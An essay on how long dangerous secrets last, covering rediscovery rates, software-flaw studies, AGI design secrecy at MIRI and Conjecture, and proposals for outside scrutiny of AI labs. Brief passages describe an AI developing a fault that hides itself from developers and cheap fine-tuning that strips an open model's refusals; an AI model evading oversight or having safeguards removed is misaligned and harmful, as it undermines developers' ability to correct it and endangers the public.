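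The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modelled independent discovery as 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 368 apples go untouched, 368 are chosen by one man, and 264 are chosen by two or more. So about 632 of the men share an apple with someone else. In a field with about as many searchers as discoveries to make, the chance that someone else will make the same discovery as you is therefore about 63 per cent, even if nobody copies anyone. With ten times as many possible discoveries, it would be about 10 per cent.

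Researchers concentrate on promising ideas rather than searching at random, so popular ideas are more likely to be found twice and obscure ones less likely. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed, and no one is known to have found them again until three botanists reported them in 1900.

Long quiet periods like this can give a discoverer false confidence, because the rate of rediscovery can jump. Suppose the rate is 2 per cent a year for five years, then rises to 50 per cent a year when somebody publishes a missing result. The secret has a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years, but only a 33 per cent chance of lasting seven. Szilard's lead on the chain reaction ended in roughly this way when the news of fission arrived. The corrected form of Grimes's formula can account for such a jump because it adds up a rate that varies over time, but the discoverer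 would have to guess when the jump will come.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen questions whether rediscovery is inevitable. He accepts that it may be for simple technologies, sometimes even down to the timing. But the number of possible designs grows so fast with complexity that almost none of them will ever be invented. If a dangerous method depends on an unlikely combination of steps, its discoverer may be the only person who ever finds it. Secrecy has the best chance of working in that case. This is less likely to hold for the methods people fear most, because a recipe simple enough for one person to follow is probably also easier to find.

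### What software flaws reveal about rediscovery

Software is one of the few fields where researchers have measured rediscovery. Many people search the same programs for the same flaws, and companies record who reported each one and when. The rate of rediscovery matters to governments, which have to decide whether to keep a flaw secret for spying or tell the software's maker, who can then fix it.

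*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses a private group's records from 2002 to 2016 of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws for which no public fix existed. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. Outsiders typically found and disclosed under 1 per cent of a given stock of flaws within 90 days, about 5.7 per cent within a year, and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

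These figures do not fit a single constant rate. If 5.7 per cent of flaws came out every year, the average life would be about 17 years. Ablon and Bogart found signs that the rate varied, since flaws that others found often came out within the first year. They also tested whether features such as the type of flaw or the software it affected predicted a long life. None did to a statistically significant degree, although the sample may have been too small to show an effect. Exploits the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because the sellers or other customers also knew about the flaws, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

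Rediscovery looks much more common in *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), which examined flaws reported to software makers. Of 1,798 serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser, 195, or 10.8 per cent, had at least two independent finders. The share was 14 per cent for the Firefox browser, 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system and 12.7 per cent across the whole collection. Only two of the 57 flaws in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, had more than one independent finder.

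The first version of *Taking Stock*, published in July 2017, gave rates about three percentage points higher for the two browsers. Herr and colleagues had relied on labels in Chrome's database that marked some reports as duplicates even though the same person, or Google's automated testing system, had submitted both. They then checked the reports by hand and published lower figures in October.

A flaw could count as rediscovered only if a second report arrived before a public fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw that has already been fixed. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so the contrast with Ablon and Bogart's 90-day figure of under 1 per cent is even sharper than the contrast between the yearly rates.

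The most likely explanation is that different people were searching in different ways. Companies pay for reports of flaws in popular browsers, which draws many people to the same code. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the private developers they studied looked for different kinds of flaws, and used different techniques, from people who publish what they find. Rediscovery therefore seems to depend both on how hard something is to find and on how many people look in the same place with the same methods.

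Neither study counts people who find a flaw and tell no one. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws become public, which is not quite what most concerns critics of government secrecy. The figures would not include a rival intelligence agency that found the same flaw and used it quietly. This omission matters for extinction-level technologies because the main worry is someone who discovers one and keeps it secret.

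A discoverer should be careful about judging the rate of rediscovery from how long her idea has been within reach. If people could have found it for 30 years and nobody seems to have done so, rediscovery next year looks unlikely. But the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for about two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm each found it within days of the other.

### When AI systems search for flaws

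The 2017 rates come from a time when people did most of the searching, helped by tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program random data until it crashes. AI systems now do much of this work. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. Besides flaws planted by the organisers, the systems found 18 real ones. According to DARPA, the software's maintainers had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel.

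One case in 18 is far too little data to estimate a new rate, but there are two reasons to expect rediscovery to become more common. First, AI makes searching easier, so more people can examine more code. Second, people may search in more similar ways. Herr and colleagues count it as rediscovery when two parties find a flaw with the same tool, and they note that attackers are likely to use any tool that is widely available. If thousands of people put the same question to the same few AI models, their searches will overlap far more than those of people using their own methods.

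Faster rediscovery may turn out well for software. A company that runs the best AI systems on its own code before release can fix the flaws that others would have found, and a secret flaw becomes less useful to everyone. A method of causing extinction may have no such fix, so faster rediscovery could bring harm and no benefit. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, a secret that would have lasted ten years on average would last one year.

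### How long a lead lasts

A country or company that is ahead has more than one secret to protect. Bostrom suggests a limit of about one generation for weapons secrets. This limit could arise if information leaks faster as the gap between rivals widens.

Leakage limits the lead only if it rises steeply enough as the lead grows. If a leader advances by half a generation a year, and a rival who only copies closes a quarter of the gap each year, the lead settles at two generations, because at that distance the rival advances as fast as the leader. If the leader doubles its pace, the lead settles at four generations, so moving faster still widens it. Under Bostrom's conjecture, the lead would stay at about one generation whatever the pace. He therefore thinks that a country far ahead might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead, particularly if weapons eventually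 reach a point where nobody can improve them further and everyone catches up. He offers the conjecture as a possibility, without data. The Soviet Union trailed by three years on the hydrogen bomb's design, which is consistent with several versions of it.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. This estimate measures a lead in ability, which can last for a different length of time than the secrets behind it. A rival can match a model's abilities without learning how the leader achieved them, by using published research, more computing power or a different method, and the leader's own technique could stay secret for years after that. Conversely, a rival might steal a design in a week and then need a year to get enough chips to use it.

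The four-month figure is more useful when the danger comes from what a model can do. If a company finds that its newest model could help people make weapons and restricts access, the restriction may protect the public only until an open-weight model can do the same. But the figure is an average, and a particular dangerous ability could spread sooner or later than general ability.

### Faster discovery and faster defence

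Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that AI will shorten the time that dangerous secrets of every kind can last. Superintelligent systems that can act in the physical world might quickly uncover recipes for ruin that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. They would also reduce the skill and resources needed to follow a recipe.

Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen does not expect such limits to last. A deep understanding of biology helps people design both medicines and weapons, and armed forces and some open-source groups will want systems without them. As evidence that others can remove the limits, he cites Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful for producing dangerous germs.

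Nielsen himself gives what he considers the best reply. Societies have usually let innovation go ahead and dealt with problems as they appeared, for example by banning the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They could control DNA synthesis equipment, screen orders and use the police and intelligence agencies, with superintelligent systems to help. In *Which Future?*, he mentions some defences that might become possible, including wearable devices that detect airborne threats and adjust the body's immune response, and buildings designed to keep germs out. He compares designing buildings this way to fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014.

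He answers that after a defence is invented, whole societies still have to adopt it, which they can do only as fast as their institutions act. He also doubts that institutions will get enough warning, since even experts can be badly wrong about a sudden advance. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who taught physics and chemistry before becoming one of America's most senior officers, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

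The disagreement depends on whether AI speeds up the adoption of defences as much as it speeds up invention and rediscovery, as an invented example shows. Suppose a defence takes two years to invent and eight to adopt, and the secret has a 5 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year. The secret then has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting until the defence is ready. If AI makes invention and rediscovery ten times as fast but leaves adoption unchanged, the defence takes 8.2 years and the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If adoption also becomes ten times as fast, the chance returns to about 60 per cent.

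So the optimists' argument depends on AI speeding up manufacturing, regulation and changes in people's habits about as much as it speeds up research. That seems unlikely for a defence that involves rebuilding ventilation systems, but more plausible for one that a few companies can install, such as an upgrade to DNA screening software. Discovery may also speed up less than Nielsen fears if finding a dangerous method requires slow experiments that thinking can't replace. He describes his picture as a heuristic, not a rigorous model, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how quickly discoveries will be made or defences deployed.

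### What to do with the time

Secrecy about a dangerous discovery mostly gives people time, and its value depends on how they use that time. Suppose that a defence takes five years to build and the secret has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year. If work starts at once, the secret has about a 59 per cent chance of lasting until the defence is ready. If the discoverer waits five years before telling anyone, the secret must last ten years, and the chance falls to about 35 per cent.

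Building a defence means telling the builders, which raises the risk of a leak. Suppose that ten people would need ten years to build it, while 1,000 people could do it in five, and that rediscovery still happens at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Grimes's formula then gives these chances that the secret lasts long enough:

| Who builds the defence | If p is 4 in a million | If p is 245 in a million |
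|---|---|---|
| Ten people, ten years | 37% | 36% |
| 1,000 people, five years | 59% | 20% |

The large team is clearly better at the low leak rate, and the small team is clearly better at the high one. Both rates come from Grimes's three cases, so the uncertainty about p is large enough to reverse the decision. The discoverer would do better to judge the people she has in mind than to rely on either number.

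If no defence is possible, a delay still gives everyone alive some extra years, and governments may be able to use them to control a scarce material or agree on a ban. But they cannot use that time if the discoverer tells nobody. If rediscovery happens at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, there is a 63 per cent chance that someone else will find the method within a decade, and nobody will have begun to prepare for it.

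## Keeping AGI designs secret and the cost to safety research

If an AGI escaped its developers' control, the main protection would be whatever safety research people had finished by then. Safety researchers need much of the same knowledge as AI developers. Keeping an AGI design secret may therefore give safety researchers more time but also slow their work.

### The case for withholding a design

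If a researcher publishes a workable design for AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe, any group with enough computing power can start building it. The least careful group then decides the outcome for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. If twenty groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 88 per cent.

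Publication also makes it harder for careful developers to take the time to make their systems safe. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom supposes that developers can finish the controls on an advanced AI only after the rest of the system works, and that this takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do the work, but one with a month's lead would fall behind rivals who don't stop. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. Sharing algorithms shortens leads, because developers then differ mainly in their computing power and data.

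Bostrom doubts that if many groups had AGI, their systems would keep one another in check, as some people hope. One reason is that systems built from the same published design might all have the same flaw.

The case for keeping an AGI design secret is weaker if somebody else will soon find it. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so secrecy could delay others only briefly. But if the remaining safety work takes six months, even a short delay could matter.

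### When safety findings also raise capabilities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought a discoverer might not be able to withhold an AGI design and still publish everything that helps safety. In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares compares two ways a theory of safe AI could turn out. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which gives lower and upper bounds for every result of a calculation. This guards against hidden rounding errors but doesn't make computers any faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which was central to developing machine learning that can recognise a picture of a cat, even though probability theory alone cannot.

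Soares thought it very hard to predict which kind of theory MIRI would find. The consequences of an insight may take five or ten years to appear, so he favoured long delays before releasing anything. He accepted that this caution would matter less if existing methods were close to producing AGI, because a new theory would have little time to influence capabilities research. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came quickly.

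Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, provides a small example of such a spillover. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. In late 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on this work while designing a language model that could process long texts more efficiently. The case shows that a finding can serve both safety and capabilities research, but not that this one sped up capabilities research by much.

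In 2023 interpretability researchers debated what they should publish. Soares supported their work but wanted researchers to keep it private if they came to understand AI systems well enough to make those systems much more capable. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that no single rule would suit every result. They suggested showing riskier results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. This requires predicting which results are risky, which Soares had found difficult.

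### MIRI's closed research

Under its 2018 policy, MIRI kept most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. It had earlier worried about publishing logical induction, a theory, with no practical engineering in it, of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure the theory was not dangerous before releasing it.

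Soares expected secrecy to make the research faster as well as safer. Researchers said they avoided whole areas of thought when they had not checked whether an idea might raise capabilities. They reported thinking more freely after MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats where they knew nothing would be shared. These reports are weak evidence, since the researchers knew what the closed rooms were for and MIRI did not measure their output. Soares also thought outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations.

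He listed several drawbacks, including less feedback from scientists elsewhere and more difficulty recruiting staff and raising money. He expected them to be substantial but still predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research considerably.

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had been looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and make safe than gradient descent, the gradual adjustment used to train today's neural networks. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some of his colleagues still hoped to rescue the work.

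One failed project is weak evidence about secrecy in general, because ambitious research often fails even when scientists do it openly. Soares did not blame secrecy, and outside critics might not have been interested. But he gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly, so the speed-up he had predicted was at best too small. Secrecy also made the failure less useful, because people who have not seen the research cannot work out which of his three explanations is correct and may try the same thing again.

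MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as its new top priority. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, explained in MIRI's strategy update that the organisation had lost hope of a technical solution arriving in time and had found the public and officials more receptive than expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI now wants major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

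Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, published a dissent alongside the strategy. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that government scientists and AI companies needed better technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. Her view raises a difficulty for any group that keeps its research private while warning the public. MIRI can warn about AGI without revealing a design, but its pessimism rests partly on its own lack of progress, and outsiders cannot fully examine the research behind that judgment.

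### Conjecture's rules for its staff

The AI safety company Conjecture went further than MIRI in writing down how secrecy should work from day to day. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts projects into three levels. Staff may discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, a private one only with certain groups, such as another safety organisation, and a public one with anyone. A new project that could conceivably raise AI capabilities starts as secret, and one senior person, initially the chief executive, Connor Leahy, knows about every such project.

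The rules cover attention hazards as well as inventions. Staff may not reveal that they use or are interested in a method for training networks faster, even if somebody else has already published it. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules loses their job.

Conjecture justified these divisions with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that they all do so is only 21 per cent. Even if each has a 99 per cent chance, it is 74 per cent. If the company splits the 30 people into six teams of five, each with its own secret, then at 95 per cent reliability each secret has a 77 per cent chance of being kept, but the chance that all six are kept is still 21 per cent. Dividing people up therefore makes each leak less damaging but does not make a leak less likely.

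Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy would limit how many colleagues a researcher could consult, even though it thought most ideas were useful only for prompting other people's thinking. It warned that not being able to discuss their work could be emotionally hard on employees, and that lonely or stressed employees would be more likely to leak. The rules were much clearer about who decides than about how, and apart from five examples, they gave no test for judging whether an idea was dangerous.

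Some writers wanted the whole field to adopt this kind of caution. In December 2023 Thane Ruthenis proposed that people not repeat what other safety researchers had told them if it would be dangerous according to someone else's view of AI risk, even one they disagreed with. One reader objected that this would let an unrelated person's fears override everyone's own judgment. The rule could suppress a great deal, since a single mistaken fear would be enough to keep a harmless result quiet.

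### How secrecy could damage safety research

Secrecy keeps outside critics away from both safety and capabilities research, but Bostrom suggests a reason why it might harm safety research more. Developers can easily measure whether a new system does more than the last one, but a system with a hidden flaw may look exactly like a safe one. They can therefore deceive themselves more easily about safety, and they have a greater need for outsiders who do not share their hopes when judging it.

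Bostrom presents this as speculation. He also mentions a possible exception for an unusually careful and altruistic group, which might lose its focus on safety if it let in less conscientious outsiders. MIRI and Conjecture could both have claimed to be such groups, but almost any group could make that claim.

Teams that cannot see one another's results also repeat work. Suppose eight teams are considering the same approach, which takes a year to test and does not work. If one team tries it and publishes the result, the other seven can spend the year on something else. If nobody publishes failures, all eight may waste a year. Capabilities researchers waste effort in the same way, but the waste does more harm in a small field like safety research. Some repetition is useful because a second team may find a mistake in the first team's work, but only if the teams can compare results.

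Newcomers cannot learn from research they are not allowed to read, and an organisation that shares little has fewer chances to try out recruits. Secrecy also makes research harder for donors to judge. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, although most of the institute's research was private. MIRI's donors had to rely largely on its reputation, its public work and anything it showed them in confidence. A new group with better ideas but no record would find it much harder to win donors' trust.

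A claim to have a dangerous secret is also hard to distinguish from a boast. Suppose that one in every 1,000 researchers who claim to know how to build AGI really does. A private reviewer recognises 90 per cent of the genuine designs but wrongly endorses 5 per cent of the others. Fewer than 2 per cent of the designs she endorses will be genuine. If a second reviewer of equal skill independently endorses one of them, its chance of being genuine rises to about 24 per cent. Private review can therefore rule out most false claims and still leave most of the endorsed ones false.

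Secrecy may affect even people who have nothing to hide. Critch and Krueger warn in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that joint research on AI's existential risks could suffer if researchers came to see sharing safety information as spreading information hazards. A researcher who cannot tell which topics are dangerous may avoid all of them, and colleagues may stop asking her questions. Secrecy could help people inside a trusted group think freely, as MIRI's experience seems to suggest, and still make conversation between groups much poorer.

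### Training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more concerned about secrecy at the companies trying to build AGI than at small safety organisations. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guesses that companies typically announce a major new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects them to hide AGI for longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competition or a government shutdown, and to use it in the meantime to develop even more powerful systems.

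In his scenario, only a few dozen people would check whether the new systems were trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. These people might have to choose, for example, whether to retrain a system so that they could monitor its reasoning, even though retraining would be very expensive and make the system somewhat less capable. They would be in a hurry and would want to believe the system was already safe. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak the secret.

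Kokotajlo thinks such a group would most likely end up with an AGI that it wrongly believed to be safe. Developers can usually notice and repair ordinary faults, but an AI might also develop a fault that leads it to stop them from noticing. Once an AI is much more capable than its developers and has access to important systems, a single such fault could be catastrophic. He also fears that, even if the AGI did exactly what its developers wanted, the few people in charge would be tempted to use it to take or keep power.

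He used to think secrecy was safer because news of progress would make rivals race harder. He now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out about a secret American project. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, which hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal test results and a "safety case" explaining why they think their systems are not endangering the public. Employees could criticise it without asking permission, and at least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model that a company still used internally. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining whether the systems were safe. He does not want companies to release a model's weights, the numbers it learns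 during training, which anyone would need to run a copy.

Kokotajlo's proposals would withhold most of a design, but they might still give rivals useful parts of it. A detailed safety case may explain how a system works, and competitors can learn from test results that a capability is possible. Rivals could also collect a model's answers through a monitored account and train their own systems to imitate them. Kokotajlo thinks companies and governments exaggerate these risks, because a well-informed adversary would already know most of what he wants them to publish.

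The Soviet precedent does not fully support Kokotajlo, since Stalin gave his own bomb top priority only after Hiroshima, despite years of reports from spies. A rival government that has read a secret report about AGI may likewise respond much more strongly to a public announcement. Kokotajlo's assumption that news no longer makes rivals work harder is plausible for companies that have already bet their future on AGI, but less so for governments that have not yet decided how much to spend on it.

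One reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that disclosure would spread power, because whoever chose the AGI's goals would still be in control. If the developers told the president, the reader argued, control would probably pass to the president. The reader added that there is currently no reliable way to combine the preferences of all humanity. These objections weaken Kokotajlo's argument about power, but not his argument that more people should look for faults.

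### What developers could be open about

Bostrom's paper makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree, because he assesses each kind of openness separately.

| What a developer discloses | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risks | Outsiders can improve the methods and use them | They may reveal other things about the system | Good, if little else becomes public |
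| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust the developer | Few | Generally good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare and supervise | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Scientific methods and source code | More people share the benefits | Leads shrink and pausing becomes harder | Risky when advanced AI is near |

Secrecy about an AGI design belongs in the last row, while most of Kokotajlo's proposals belong in the other three. Someone could therefore accept the case for withholding designs and still want companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they test them. A post published by the Future of Life Institute similarly distinguishes technical information, such as source code, from strategic information, such as a developer's goals and timelines.

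Bostrom thinks developers could be open about science and code at first and become secretive later, since most of what they publish early will have spread by the time AGI is close. But openness is partly meant to reassure people that nobody will monopolise the benefits of AI, and a company that can stop sharing whenever it likes cannot offer much reassurance.

His favourable view of sharing safety methods also depends on whether developers can share them without revealing much else. Soares doubted that developers could judge this in advance for new theories. They probably can for a test that only checks whether a finished system lies, but a deeper theory of how AI systems form goals might also help people build better systems.

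### Secrecy at AI companies

In 2017 Bostrom described most of the leading AI developers as highly but not completely open. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position.

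Outsiders can't easily tell how much safety motivates such decisions. Either safety or competition would lead a company to hide methods that make AI more capable. A company that cared only about safety would publish its safety results quickly, while one that cared only about competition would hide any that could help its rivals, including methods that made its products more reliable. Most companies probably have both motives, so they would still have a commercial reason to keep a method secret even if researchers showed that it was harmless.

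OpenAI's restrictions on its GPT-6 Astra model have a clearer safety purpose. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would be able to use the model's full cyber capabilities. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

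OpenAI disclosed that the ability exists but limited access to a small group. The restriction can give defenders time to find and repair software flaws before attackers have an equally capable tool. Giving people access to a model also has an advantage over sharing its design, because a company can close the account of someone who misuses the model but cannot make anyone forget how to build it. However, safety researchers outside the group cannot study the abilities that worry OpenAI most.

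### Possible compromises

The simplest compromise is to publish safety results but not designs. This works well for results that apply to many systems, such as a general method for detecting deception. It works less well when a safeguard depends on the details of the system it protects, a possibility Bostrom takes seriously. Outsiders could then read a description of the safeguard but could not check whether it worked.

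Letting vetted outsiders see the private details would solve part of this problem. Conjecture planned to do this before making a private project public. Everyone working on the project and a large majority of a panel of trusted outsiders would have to agree to the release. The candidates it mentioned for the panel included Eliezer Yudkowsky and the safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Such a panel could catch mistakes and confirm that a claimed secret was real. But safety research is a small field, and if every organisation asked the same few people, they would all share those people's blind spots. Panel members would also attract spies, as would the people answering a hotline for dangerous ideas. Requiring every project member to agree would let one mistaken objection block a harmless result.

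A more ambitious plan is to place independent evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei proposed this in September 2026, in the essay where he called for slower AI development, and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI. Embedded evaluators could in principle examine a system during training and read internal safety reports, instead of only testing a finished product. That would directly address Kokotajlo's main fear by making it much harder for a company to hide an AGI for months.

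How much evaluators help will depend on the terms they work under. If they can report only to the company's executives, the same small group will still decide which warnings to take seriously. If the company can choose or dismiss them, they may avoid unwelcome conclusions, and even independent evaluators may come to share the outlook of the people they work with every day. A company would give up much more control if it let evaluators publish their conclusions without its approval, even if technical details stayed private.

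There would also be few embedded evaluators. If 20 joined 40 company employees already checking a system, the number of people looking for faults would rise by half. Kokotajlo wants at least 10,000 outsiders to have access. Unless the evaluators could share what they learned with other safety researchers, they would do little to prevent duplicated work or help newcomers. The commitments are only weeks old, so it is too early to judge them by results.

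### Measuring which work secrecy slows more

Secrecy about AI is useful only if it improves the chance that safety research is ready before AGI arrives. Suppose the safety work would take another 10 years and AGI another 12, which leaves a margin of two years. If secrecy slows AGI by 20 per cent and safety research by 10 per cent, the margin grows to 3.4 years. If the percentages are reversed, it shrinks to 1.2 years.

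Slowing safety research and AGI development by the same proportion still changes the gap between them. If safety research would finish two years before AGI, and secrecy makes both take 20 per cent longer, the margin grows to 2.4 years. But if safety research would take 12 years and AGI only 10, the same slowdown makes safety research 2.4 years late instead of two. People who think safety research is behind should therefore require secrecy to slow AGI development more than it slows safety research.

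The real percentages can't be worked out from the histories of MIRI and Conjecture, because nobody knows what would have happened if they had published everything. Rediscovery times would be more informative. AI companies could measure them by recording when their staff first reached a result and when someone outside published the same one. If rivals matched hidden capabilities methods within months, while hidden safety results stayed unknown for years, secrecy would be holding back safety research more than capabilities research.

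Organisations could also open their old files after a fixed delay. MIRI's private research from 2017 to 2020 would be a good place to start, if its staff now consider it harmless. Independent reviewers could assess whether MIRI had missed errors, whether other groups had repeated the work, and whether the ideas would have made AI more capable. If they found few errors and several ideas that would have sped up capabilities research, the case for the secrecy policy would be much stronger than it looks today.

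A company could measure the value of outside reviewers more directly by giving teams of outside researchers access to the same new model at randomly chosen dates, then counting the serious faults they found that its own staff had missed. If early access led to many more discoveries, secrecy would be doing safety a great deal of harm. Researchers could measure the opposite risk, that publishing safety findings advances capabilities, by tracing how often capabilities projects made real use of those findings, as Fu and colleagues did with research on induction heads.

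Companies hold most of the information needed for these studies and have commercial reasons not to release it. Embedded evaluators could collect some of it, such as the dates of discoveries, and publish the totals without describing the methods.
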